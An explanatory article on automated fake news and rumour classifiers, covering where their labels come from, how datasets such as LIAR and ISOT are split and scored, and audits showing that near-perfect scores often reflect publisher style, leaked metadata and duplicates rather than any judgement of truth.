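# Fake news classifiers and the evaluation of AI systems that judge whether claims are true

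## How systems that judge truth work and how their accuracy is measured

Fact-checking means establishing whether a claim is true. Newspapers and magazines check their own articles before they print them, and organisations such as the American website PolitiFact check what politicians have already said. A single claim can take a professional several hours or even days to check (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, 2021), and far more claims appear than anyone can check by hand. Since about 2017, computer scientists have therefore built classifiers to separate false news from true. These programs learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. Many scored above 90 per cent in their makers' tests, and some above 99, but they often did far worse on publishers, events and datasets that were absent from their training.

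Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. Gong, Sinnott and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detection through Graph-based Neural Networks*, define fake news as news that is intentionally or verifiably false and a rumour as unverified information that may prove true or false, but note that many studies use the two words interchangeably. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, write of "unreliable news" instead, because they do not try to identify an author's intent. Guo and colleagues point out that fake news detection usually judges whole articles and sometimes sorts them by criteria other than truth, such as whether they are satire. Whichever term is used, each example in a dataset has a veracity label, which is the verdict the classifier has to reproduce.

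### What the system has to go on

Some systems receive only the text. The simplest kind, a logistic regression on a "bag of words", gives every word in its vocabulary a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a headline and turns the sum into a probability that the item is false. It ignores word order. Zhou and colleagues ran such a model alongside RoBERTa, a neural network that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and that they trained further on labelled articles. RoBERTa takes account of order and context, but neither program can look anything up, so both can learn only which ways of writing go with which label. Guo and colleagues object that systems of this kind miss false claims that are well presented, including machine-written ones.

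Often the text does not contain enough information to judge a claim. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), eight human experts and one AI annotator sorted claims from 29 datasets by whether they could be judged from the wording alone. All nine found that at least half of the claims could not be judged by a system that cannot search for evidence. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator. Longer passages were easier to judge because they include some of their context. A language model such as GPT-4, when asked for a verdict without a search tool, also has only the text and whatever its training data held about the subject up to its training cutoff, the date after which that data contains little or nothing.

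A second family of systems also uses the record of how a story spread on a social network. Gong and colleagues describe the usual input as a set of engagements, each made up of a user, that user's post and a time. Linking each comment or repost to the post it responds to produces a propagation graph. A graph neural network then represents each node as a list of numbers, adjusts each list using its neighbours' lists, and passes a summary of the whole graph to a classifier. Some versions add who follows whom, or what the users posted in the past. Designers hope that false stories spread differently from true ones and draw different replies. These systems have little spread data until people begin sharing the story, and those who spread false news can deliberately alter the pattern.

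Fact-checkers look for evidence. In a 2020 debate Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact ruled the claim false after finding a gain of about 450,000 under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama from the start of the recovery. Automated versions of this work follow a sequence that Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel proposed in 2014. The system picks out a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence from a document collection or the web, and predicts a verdict from the claim and the evidence together. Many systems also produce a justification. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the system seldom assesses whether the evidence is reliable. It judges whether the claim agrees with a source that someone has decided to trust, often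 Wikipedia. Many datasets add a third label for claims on which the evidence is insufficient. *Show Me the Work* (2025) cites a content analysis which found that only 31 per cent of papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

The newest task is hallucination detection, which means predicting whether a language model's output contains false or unsupported statements. A hallucination detector has no publisher or repost history to use as evidence. Depending on its design, it may receive a document that the model was supposed to summarise, several further answers to the same question, or the numerical activity inside the model. A summary can contain an unsupported statement that is true, if it adds a fact missing from its source document, or a supported statement that is false, if it repeats the document's mistake.

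### Where the labels come from

A classifier's labels determine what it learns to classify as false, and most labels come from fact-checkers, ratings of publishers or groups of laypeople.

According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), a PolitiFact writer researches a claim and recommends one of six ratings, from True down to Pants on Fire, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The editors weigh the exact wording, what the speaker said before and after, and the point the speaker was trying to make. The speaker bears the burden of proof, and the editors base their ruling on the information available when the speaker made the statement. Because the editors consider this context, a dataset that keeps only the sentence loses part of what they judged. Thibault and colleagues give a case in which PolitiFact marked a statement false because it accompanied a fake video. The statement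 in the dataset does not mention the video, and by itself it would be true.

Researchers also often simplify the ratings. To compare datasets, Thibault and colleagues count "mostly true" as true and "mostly false" as false, although PolitiFact's Mostly False is for statements that contain an element of truth. PolitiFact's rulings are also a poor sample of what people ordinarily say, because its staff choose statements that are newsworthy, likely to spread and likely to make a listener wonder whether they are true.

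Checking single claims takes a lot of work, so the largest datasets instead apply one rating of a publisher to every article it has printed. For example, NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* describes how the company's journalists score news sites on nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in all. Avoiding false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level is worth 22 points. The other 78 are for responsible reporting, corrections, the separation of news from opinion, honest headlines, labelled advertising, and disclosure of owners, editors and writers. A site that passed on false content, responsible reporting and headlines but failed everything else would score 50, which is in the band that NewsGuard calls unreliable. A site that failed only on false content would score 78 and count as "generally credible". However, NewsGuard lists that failure as a possible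 reason for failing the responsible-reporting criterion too, which would reduce the score to 60.

Ratings of this kind go wrong in both directions when applied to single articles. Zhou and colleagues show an accurate *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. It is labelled "unreliable" because Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site, had given the paper a low factual rating. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) hired professional fact-checkers to judge popular articles soon after publication. Three of the five articles they picked each day came from low-quality sites. In one batch of 155, the checkers' most common verdict was "false or misleading" for 37 articles, "true" for 102 and "could not determine" for 16. If the batch had the same mix of sources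 as the daily selection, about 93 articles came from low-quality sites. Even if all 37 false or misleading articles were among them, about 60 per cent of the 93 were not judged false or misleading. Errors in the other direction are harder to count. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues found social media users sharing true articles from reliable outlets to support misleading narratives, which cannot be detected from a publisher's rating.

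Crowd judgements are the remaining source. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) took 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking and showed 1,128 Americans the headlines and opening lines of 20 each. Three professionals researched the same articles in full. When the publisher's name was shown, the average rating of 22 laypeople correlated with the professionals' average at 0.66, slightly above the 0.62 at which the professionals correlated with one another. The crowd did well by this standard, but the professionals themselves agreed only moderately. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary users judging news in real time could not effectively identify false stories compared with professionals. Asking people to search online does not reliably help either. In the first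 experiment by Aslett and colleagues, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. A crowd label collected from headlines is best read as a measure of how believable an item looks to people who have not investigated it.

### How researchers divide a dataset

A classifier can memorise the examples it was trained on, so researchers test it on examples it hasn't seen. They usually split a dataset into three parts. The classifier adjusts its weights on the training set. Its developers use the validation set to choose between versions and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for a final measurement. If they keep adjusting the classifier to raise its test score, the test set becomes a second validation set and the final score will be too high.

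The most common way to divide a dataset into training and test sets is at random, which is called a random split. Suppose a dataset holds a thousand articles from each of ten publishers, and each publisher's articles all share one label. After a random split, every publisher in the test set is also in the training set. A program that learned to recognise the ten house styles, but nothing about truth, could label every test article correctly. Zhou and colleagues describe this danger as memorising the mapping from site to label.

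A disjoint split reserves some publishers, topics or events for the test, which removes the overlap only for the property the researchers chose. Different outlets tend to cover the same story within a few days, so a test set of unfamiliar publishers may still be full of familiar events. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend splitting by publisher and date together.

### What the scores measure

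A classifier might flag the articles it predicts to be false in a test set of 100, of which 20 are labelled false and 80 true. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the classifier's correct and incorrect predictions for each label.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled false | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Labelled true | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all articles on which prediction and label agree, which here is (16 + 72) / 100, or 88 per cent. That is only eight percentage points above the 80 per cent that a program would reach by never flagging anything.

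Precision is the share of flagged articles that are false news, here 16 / 24, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of false news that the classifier flags, here 16 / 20, or 80 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, since a classifier that flags fewer articles raises fewer false alarms but misses more false news. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.73.

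For the true articles, precision is 72 / 76 and recall is 72 / 80, so F1 is 0.92. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.73 + 0.92) / 2, or about 0.83, and it gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. The program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero on false news and 0.89 on true news, so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

Most classifiers produce a graded suspicion score, and their developers choose the threshold above which an item counts as flagged. AUC measures performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of false items caught against the share of true items wrongly flagged. It equals the chance that a random false item gets a more suspicious score than a random true one, with ties counting half, and guessing gives 0.5. If flagged and not flagged are the only two scores, AUC can be calculated from the table.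 There are 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of a false and a true article. The classifier ranks 16 × 72 = 1,152 of them correctly and ties on 416, so the AUC is (1,152 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.85. Crowds of 26 laypeople in the study by Allen and colleagues reached 0.86 at telling articles that the professionals called true from the rest. Unlike precision, which depends heavily on the base rate (the share of false items in the stream), AUC does not depend on it.

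### From a test score to an ability

All of these figures measure how well a program's answers match the labels on examples it did not train on. Readers of the papers, and sometimes their authors, infer that a program that does well on held-out examples from a dataset can tell whether claims are true. The rest of the evidence bears on whether that inference is justified.

If the test examples are a random draw from the stream on which the system will work, its score on them is a fair estimate of how often it will match the same kind of label in use. But news brings new events and new publishers every week, and this condition fails when the data a system meets in use differs from the data it was trained or validated on, which is known as distribution shift. The system may also have relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in one dataset but has no bearing on whether the claim is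 true, such as house style in the ten-publisher example. Thibault and colleagues warn that because so many claims are impossible to judge from their text, a comparison of text-only methods may pick out the one that best learns shortcuts. A low score on a second dataset also needs careful interpretation, since that dataset's labels may come from a different source and mean something different.

The literature on high scores uses the word "ceiling" in two unrelated senses. One is the saturation of a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset and scoring rule for comparing systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the point at which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance observed on the benchmark. If the top models are indistinguishable but score far below that level, the paper calls it stagnation. Matching human performance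 is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation. A saturated benchmark no longer ranks the best systems, but saturation doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

The label ceiling is the score a perfectly correct system would get when some of the labels are wrong. If 6 labels in 100 are mistaken, that system scores 94. A classifier that scores 98 on the same test must have reproduced at least 4 of the mistakes. When labels come from publisher ratings, a classifier can do this by recognising the publisher. For example, a program that recognises the *Daily Mail* is marked right on the Roy Moore story, even though the story is true and a program that correctly judged it so would be marked wrong.

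## Scores on held-out examples from the same dataset

Most developers of fake news classifiers have treated the task as a choice between two labels, fake and real, according to *Fake news detection*, a survey of the field's datasets. Scores on held-out examples ranged from under 30 per cent, on a dataset with six labels, to over 99 per cent. They usually depended far more on the dataset than on the classifier.

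### LIAR: short political statements with six labels

Before 2017 the public datasets of fact-checked claims were too small to train a classifier on. Wang (2017) pointed out in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* that one held 221 statements and another 300 rumours. Wang downloaded about a decade of PolitiFact rulings and released 12,836 of them as a dataset called LIAR. Each item is a statement of about 18 words from a debate, press release, advertisement, interview or Facebook post, together with its speaker, subject and context. The labels are PolitiFact's six ratings, including "barely true", the older name for Mostly False.

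PolitiFact also rates whether politicians have changed their positions, and Wang merged those ratings into the others, so that "full flop" became "false". A politician who reverses a position may not have said anything untrue, so these few labels don't measure whether a claim is true. Wang also read a sample of PolitiFact's reports to see whether he agreed with the rulings. The agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. He could see PolitiFact's reasoning, so the check was not independent.

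Wang kept 1,283 statements for the test. A program that always gave the most common label would have been right on 20.8 per cent of them. Logistic regression on the words reached 24.7 per cent. A convolutional network, which slides small filters along a sentence to detect useful phrases, reached 27.0 per cent. Adding the speaker's party, job, home state and past ratings raised accuracy to 27.4 per cent, the best result in the paper. Wang concluded that such information significantly improves accuracy, but the gain on this test set was about five statements. On the validation set, the same addition lowered accuracy from 26.0 to 24.7 per cent.

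LIAR lists how many times PolitiFact gave each speaker each of the five ratings below True, and these counts include the statement that the program has to judge. Wang warned users to subtract that statement from the counts. A developer who forgets to do so gives the program part of the answer.

Progress since then has been slow. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (2024) lists only three other results that use all six labels and no information beyond the text, the best of which is 34.5 per cent, from 2020. Other researchers changed the task. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts the three lowest ratings as fake and the three highest, including half-true, as true. Scores on this version cannot be compared with Wang's, because a program that always answers "true" would get 56 per cent.

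A larger successor, LIAR2, appeared in 2024 with about 23,000 statements and six labels. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, used it to study contamination, which is the presence of test material in a language model's training data. Four small language models, with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, scored between 14.6 and 17.3 per cent, about the same as random guessing among six labels. After the researchers trained all four further on LIAR2's own data, including the labels, the three smallest scored between 30 and 32 per cent. Training one of them in the same way on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative raised its score on that test from 29 to 92 per cent. PolitiFact's ratings are evidently hard for small models to reproduce even after training on the answers. A LIAR2 score of 30 per cent from a model with undisclosed training data may also be partly due to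 memorisation.

### ISOT: word counts and whole articles

Ahmed collected whole political articles from 2016 for *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (2017), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada. The 12,600 true articles came from the news agency Reuters. The 12,600 false ones came from a collection on the dataset-sharing website Kaggle, compiled from sites that PolitiFact considered unreliable.

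Ahmed's classifiers counted n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. One way of weighting the counts was TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

TF-IDF = (n / L) × (1 + log(D / d))

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the article, L is the article's length in words, D is the number of articles and d is the number that contain the word. If "people" makes up 5 of an article's 200 words and occurs in 100 of 500 articles, its weight is 0.025 × 1.70, or about 0.042, using logarithms to base 10. If all 500 articles contained the word, its weight would be only 0.025, because the formula gives more weight to words that occur in fewer articles.

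A linear support vector machine was the most accurate of the six programs Ahmed tried. Like logistic regression, it gives each word a coefficient and adds up the results, but it is trained to leave as wide a gap as possible between the two classes. Ahmed used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the dataset into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four.

An early version of the experiment, on articles from several years and a wide range of political topics, gave 98 per cent accuracy. In response, Ahmed narrowed the material for the final experiment to 2,000 articles about the 2016 American election, half true and half false, and the best accuracy fell to 92 per cent. A smaller training set may explain part of the fall, but accuracy would also fall if the first program had been telling years and subjects apart as well as true and false news. Single words worked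 best, and with runs of four words the same program reached only 81 per cent.

The corpus that Ahmed and colleagues then released to other researchers again has the broader mix. It is known as ISOT, after their research group, or as the "Fake and Real News" dataset. According to *FakeSwarm* (2023), it contains 21,417 true and 23,481 false articles from 2015 to 2018. Its labels follow from where an article appeared, since every true article comes from Reuters and every false one from a site with a bad reputation. Even so, later papers often class ISOT among the datasets with a label for each article, as *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) does.

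Scores on ISOT soon came close to the maximum. *Strengthening False Information Propagation Detection* (Karim, Asad and Azam, 2024) reports 99.81 per cent for a linear support vector machine using plain word counts, and 99.98 per cent for BERT, the neural network on which RoBERTa is based. However, the paper also reports that BERT made 26 errors on the 8,980 test articles, an accuracy of 99.71 per cent. By that count the support vector machine did better, since its score implies about 17 errors. It trained in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, while BERT took an hour and three quarters on a graphics processor.

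### Writing style and transformers

Some researchers looked for signs of falsehood in writing style. The program in *In Search of Credible News* (2019) combined word counts with article length, the share of words in capitals, punctuation, pronouns and the balance of positive and negative language. Others have added readability scores, grammatical structure and psychological categories of words. Karim and colleagues report that one combination of vocabulary, grammar and meaning reached an F1 of 0.78.

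The articles used to train a style classifier often come from few writers. The University of Washington's *Fact Checking* project gathered 33,449 propaganda articles from two websites and took its hoaxes from two others. A program could therefore separate propaganda from hoaxes by house style, as in the ten-publisher example. With a random split, this can happen even when there are many more publishers. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) used 14,240 pages from 137 sites, or about 104 per site, so a random split would put pages from nearly every site in both the training and test sets.

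BERT is a transformer network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words before and after it. Developers add a final layer that turns these lists into a label and then fine-tune the whole network, which means continuing its training on labelled news. Narang (2021), in *FakeBERT*, described a more elaborate version that passes BERT's output through several convolutional networks side by side, each with filters of a different width to respond to phrases of different lengths. Its reported accuracy was 98.90 per cent. Kishi and colleagues count it among the many systems whose developers relied on a small dataset and a random split.

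On the ISOT dataset, a transformer has little room to improve on simpler classifiers. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) reports F1 scores on a random split of 0.9993 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.9905 for a linear classifier that uses weighted word counts.

### Datasets that record how stories spread

FakeNewsNet, which Kai Shu and colleagues released in 2018, combines news articles with the Twitter posts that shared them. Its labels come from PolitiFact and from GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms' *FakeNewsNet* page, Twitter's rules and publishers' copyright prevent the team from distributing the complete dataset, so they provide lists of articles and a program to download the rest. Pages and posts disappear over time, so two teams that download the dataset in different years may test on different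 articles.

Kishi and colleagues used the titles and texts of 18,018 FakeNewsNet articles, most of them about entertainment. On a random split, BERT reached an accuracy of 83.7 per cent and a macro F1 of 0.768. A program that labelled every article real would reach an accuracy of about 75.3 per cent, because that is the share of articles that are real.

The best-known rumour datasets consist of social media posts and the responses to them. Jing Ma and colleagues built one in 2016 from 4,664 stories on the Chinese platform Weibo, taking the false rumours from the platform's own service for reporting misinformation. In 2017 Ma, Wei Gao and Kam-Fai Wong published Twitter15 and Twitter16, which contain 1,490 and 818 original tweets with their replies and retweets. Both use four labels: true rumour, false rumour, unverified rumour and non-rumour. For PHEME, Arkaitz Zubiaga and colleagues had journalists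 label Twitter conversations about breaking news, such as the 2015 attack on *Charlie Hebdo*. A widely used version has 5,802 conversations from five events. Its main labels are rumour and non-rumour, so a program can do well without judging whether any claim is true. Because the conversations are grouped by event, Zubiaga and colleagues tested their own system on events it had not been trained on.

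Bi-GCN is one of the best-known networks for such data. Gong and colleagues explain that it models a rumour's spread with one part that passes information from the original post down to the replies and another that passes it back up. Some later designs take snapshots of the graph as it grows, and others learn to give less weight to doubtful links.

In 2020 Tian Bian and colleagues reported that their Bi-GCN had accuracies of 96.1 per cent on Weibo, 88.6 on Twitter15 and 88.0 on Twitter16. An earlier network that read the posts in sequence had reached 93.4 per cent on Weibo and 83.4 on a Twitter dataset, according to *MCred*. One percentage point on Twitter16 is about eight tweets, so small gains there mean little. The replies may also contain other people's fact-checking. If a reply links to a debunking article, the program can get the label right by reading that reply.

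### A contrast that should have raised doubts

Raw accuracy overstates how well a program does when there are few labels or one label dominates. A fairer measure is the program's improvement over always giving the most common label, divided by the largest improvement possible. For Wang's best result on LIAR, this is (27.4 − 20.8) / (100 − 20.8), or about 8 per cent.

| Dataset and program | Labels | Always the most common label (%) | Accuracy (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
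|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR, text and speaker data (Wang) | 6 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 8 |
| LIAR, best text-only result, from 2020 | 6 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 17 |
| FakeNewsNet, BERT (Kishi and colleagues) | 2 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 34 |
| Twitter16, Bi-GCN | 4 | 25.1 | 88.0 | 84 |
| Twitter15, Bi-GCN | 4 | 25.1 | 88.6 | 85 |
| Weibo, Bi-GCN | 2 | 50.4 | 96.1 | 92 |
| ISOT, word counts (Karim and colleagues) | 2 | 51.5 | 99.8 | over 99 |

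On this measure, similar programs that read only words closed less than a tenth of the gap on LIAR and nearly all of it on ISOT. Researchers described both results as detecting fake news. Karim and colleagues list 27.4 per cent on LIAR in the same table as their own 99.81 per cent. The table has no column for the dataset, so the difference looks like one between methods. They also attribute the lower figure to logistic regression, but in Wang's paper it belongs to the convolutional network with speaker data.

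Part of the difference has innocent causes. LIAR's statements are very short, so they give a classifier much less to work with than an article of several hundred words, and a classifier that answers "half-true" when PolitiFact said "mostly true" gets no credit for being close. These causes cannot explain all of the difference, because scores also vary widely among collections of full articles with only two labels. Kishi and colleagues trained the same BERT model on several such collections, and on random splits its macro F1 was 0.999 on ISOT and 0.768 on FakeNewsNet. Subject matter might explain the lower score on FakeNewsNet, which is mostly entertainment news, but not the 0.787 on NELA-GT-2019, which is dominated by politics, as ISOT is. ISOT's true articles all come from one publisher, whereas NELA-GT-2019 covers 261 news sources and takes its labels from ratings of publishers.

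Verma also takes the near-tie between simple and sophisticated programs as a warning. He argues that if a program that ignores word order does as well as a transformer, the information that separates the classes is probably shallow. This doesn't always follow, since simple programs also match sophisticated ones on problems that really are easy. But professionals need hours of research to judge whether an article is true, and it would be surprising if a program could get the answer right 998 times in 1,000 from the article's vocabulary alone.

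### What a random split can establish

With 8,980 test articles from ISOT, chance in the choice of test set would move a score of 99.81 per cent by only about a tenth of a point either way. The scores therefore show that the program can use the text to tell the two classes in this collection apart almost every time. That would be useful to someone who wanted to sort more articles from the same sources and years into the same two classes.

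They do not establish what the program found. Verma puts this formally by treating each article d as a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's signature in style and formatting and c is the content that bears on whether the article is true. Training looks for a rule f that minimises

R(f) = E[1(f(d) ≠ y)],

the expected share of articles for which the rule's answer differs from the label y. Nothing in this formula favours c over s. If s predicts the label and is easier to extract, training will settle on s. The held-out score will not reveal it, because s predicts the label just as well in the test set.

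The mutual information between s and y is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In ISOT, the publisher determines the label, so their mutual information is just under one bit, about the maximum possible with two labels. In ordinary news it is much lower. As Verma notes, a larger network or more articles from the same sources would not solve this problem, because both would only help the program learn s more precisely.

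Low scores are easier to interpret. A random split makes the test examples about as similar to the training examples as they will ever be, so a program that does poorly on them is unlikely to do better on next year's news. The low scores on LIAR are therefore fairly strong evidence that the wording of a short political statement is of little use for predicting how PolitiFact will rate it, at least with the programs researchers have tried.

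## Audits of what the classifiers were reading

A high score on a random split doesn't show which features of the text produced it. One way to find out is to remove a suspected cue from the data, keep the classifier the same, and measure how far the score falls. Verma did this for ISOT, which contrasts Reuters articles with articles from disreputable sites. For most experiments he used logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, because anyone can inspect its weights. As a control, he shuffled the labels at random and reran the whole procedure. The AUC was 0.497, about chance level, so the procedure itself was not leaking the labels.

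### Three leaks in ISOT

Every ISOT article has a subject field. Verma trained a classifier on that field alone, and it labelled every test article correctly, for an F1 of 1.000. Each true article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and each false one has one of six others, including "politics" and "left-news", so the classifier only has to learn which label goes with each subject.

Earlier users of the dataset had examined this field and missed the leak. *FakeSwarm* describes the subjects of the two classes as overlapping and concludes that they do not help distinguish true from false. Presumably a human reader would see "politics" and "politicsNews" as one category, but a classifier treats them as different words. The speaker histories in LIAR are a similar leak, because they include the rating that the program has to predict. A metadata-only check, in which the classifier gets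 every field except the text, would expose both leaks.

The news agency's name also gives away which articles are labelled true. It appears in 99.2 per cent of the true articles, usually in an opening such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)", and in 0.04 per cent of the false ones. This leak is easier to see, and *FakeSwarm* reports removing it.

The third leak is duplication. Verma found 6,251 repeated texts, of which 6,026 were in the false class. After a random split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4 per cent) also appeared word for word in the training set, so a classifier can label these correctly from memory. The true overlap is probably higher, since Verma searched only for exact copies. Duplicates were also concentrated in the false class in Weibo-16, a version of the Weibo dataset that Jing Ma and colleagues built. *Mining Dual Emotion for Fake News Detection* (2019) reports that removing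 them cut the number of false items from 2,312 to 1,355 and left the number of true items unchanged.

Verma then measured how much the leaks mattered. With the subject field left out but the other two leaks in place, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.9935. Removing the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.0070, and removing the agency's name lowered it by 0.0049. Removing both lowered it to 0.9814, nearly tripling the shortfall from a perfect score. That score is still far too high for a program that cannot look anything up.

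### What remained after the cleaning

To see how easy the remaining difference was to learn, Verma trained the classifier on progressively smaller samples. Its F1 was 0.68 with 135 articles, 0.87 with 271, and 0.93 with 543, which was 2 per cent of the training set. This check is easy to run, but a high score on it does not by itself show that a classifier is flawed, because some legitimate tasks can also be learned from a few hundred examples. Judging whether news is true is unlikely to be one of them, since the 543 articles cannot have contained the facts needed to check thousands of others.

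He also deleted the words with the largest weights and retrained the classifier. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. With only the headline, it was 0.927. So the classifier did not depend on a short list of giveaway words that a developer could have filtered out.

The deleted words suggest that the classifier had been using style and subject matter, neither of which bears on whether an article is true. Words that counted strongly toward "true" included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", all typical of Reuters copy. Words that counted strongly toward "false" included "video", "featured image" and "getty images", which come from web pages with embedded media and photo credits. Verma concludes that the remaining signal is editorial style. Style probably accounts for most of it, but "obama", "hillary", "gop" and "republican" were also among the 20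 strongest words, and these reflect subject matter more than style.

### New topics

A shortcut causes no visible errors while it works, so Verma looked for conditions in which it might fail. He trained classifiers on Reuters's "politicsNews" and three of the false categories, then tested them on "worldnews" and the other three false categories. He drew the validation set from the training topics because a developer preparing a system for new topics has no labelled examples of them. He compared DistilBERT with the linear classifier that had scored highest on the random split's validation set.

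The linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807, but the share of false articles also fell, from 46 to 12 per cent. That lowers F1 even if the classifier's error rates stay the same, because there are more true articles to flag wrongly for each false one. On the random split, the classifier wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 true articles, or 0.6 per cent. Verma's figures imply a rate of about 5.5 per cent on the new topics. The test set held roughly 9,700 true articles, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 530 of them while correctly flagging 1,250 false ones, a precision of 0.70. When Verma drew random subsets of the true articles so that false ones again made up 46 per cent, F1 rose to 0.943. The changed base rate therefore accounts for nearly 14 of the 18 points lost, and more frequent mistakes for nearly 5.

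Some of those 5 points reflect a threshold that no longer suited the scores. AUC, which depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate, fell from 0.9995 to 0.987. The classifier had misranked about one in 2,000 pairs of a true and a false article, and it now misranked about one in 78. Verma gives more weight to average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds, and treats its fall from 0.9995 to 0.948 as the real loss. Average precision does depend on the base rate, although he describes it as immune. Random scores would get about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second.

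| Program and test | F1 | F1 with 46 per cent false articles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random split | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.9995 |
| Linear, new topics | 0.807 | 0.943 | 0.987 |
| DistilBERT, random split | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DistilBERT, new topics | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.965 |

DistilBERT did much worse. It flagged 99.9 per cent of the false articles but also about 77 per cent of the true ones, and its F1 of 0.259 was not far above the 0.213 for flagging everything. The changed base rate explains only part of this, because even with 46 per cent false articles, DistilBERT's F1 was 0.689, against 0.631 for flagging everything. Its AUC of 0.965 means that it still usually scored a false article as more likely to be false than a true one, and the best possible threshold would have raised F1 on the actual test set to 0.80. But finding that threshold requires labelled articles on the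 new topics, which the developer does not have.

The developer would have had no warning of the low test score, because DistilBERT's F1 on the validation set was 0.9995, slightly higher than in the random-split experiment. When Verma repeated the training with five random seeds, validation F1 was close to 1 every time, but test F1 averaged 0.26.

Splitting the articles by date instead barely lowered the scores. Both programs still had an AUC above 0.999 on the most recent articles, presumably because the same publishers kept writing about the same things in the same style. Holding back the newest articles for testing is a common way to make a test more realistic, but on ISOT it would have given false reassurance.

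### From articles to short statements

Verma also trained the classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR, counting PolitiFact's three lowest ratings as false. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the other linear classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than always answering "true", which would have been right 56.4 per cent of the time.

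Verma calls this the decisive test. It shows that a score of 0.99 on ISOT does not reflect a general ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is weaker evidence of why the classifier failed. As Verma acknowledges, the test changed the length of the text as well as its source, since LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles, which average 415 words. Even programs trained on LIAR's own statements do poorly on it. A classifier that had learned something useful about false articles could therefore still have failed the test. Verma suggests repeating it on full articles from the NELA-GT collections.

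His other results are also limited, because they come from one dataset and one transformer, which he trained for two passes without tuning. The topic split changed more than the topic, since the subject labels also separate different sections and perhaps different websites.

### Why training cannot separate provenance from truth

Verma explains the results as a problem of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot show which of two rules is right. If every training article from a reputable publisher is true and every article from the others is false, a rule based on the publisher and a rule based on truth both classify the training data without error. Training usually produces the easier rule, which relies on the publisher's style. Telling the rules apart would require articles with the same publisher but different labels. Even one correctly labelled false article from a reputable publisher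 would be evidence against the publisher rule.

ISOT counts accurate stories from disreputable sites as false. It probably contains many such stories, judging by the fact-checks that Aslett and colleagues commissioned. If they make up a share ε of the dataset, a program that judged truth perfectly would have an error of at least ε, while the provenance rule would have none. Training would then favour the provenance rule instead of leaving the two tied.

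Experiments in another field support the idea that a model needs some counterexamples to learn the real cause instead of a shortcut. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a paper on generating video with sound, reports simulations that varied how closely a shortcut correlated with the real cause. Longer training made the model rely more on the real cause when the correlation was 0.95 or lower, but more on the shortcut when it was exactly 1.

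Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied programs that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first nearly always follows from it. "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" implies "The doctor mentioned the manager", but "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists". Only 727 of 393,000 training pairs broke the pattern. On a test designed to defeat the shortcut, a large version of RoBERTa was right 77 per cent of the time, while a BERT network with no pre-training on general text was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When the researchers removed the training pairs that contradicted the shortcut, most of the pre-trained models also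 fell to near-random accuracy. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. General knowledge of English had helped the models learn from rare counterexamples but could not replace them, and ISOT contains no counterexamples.

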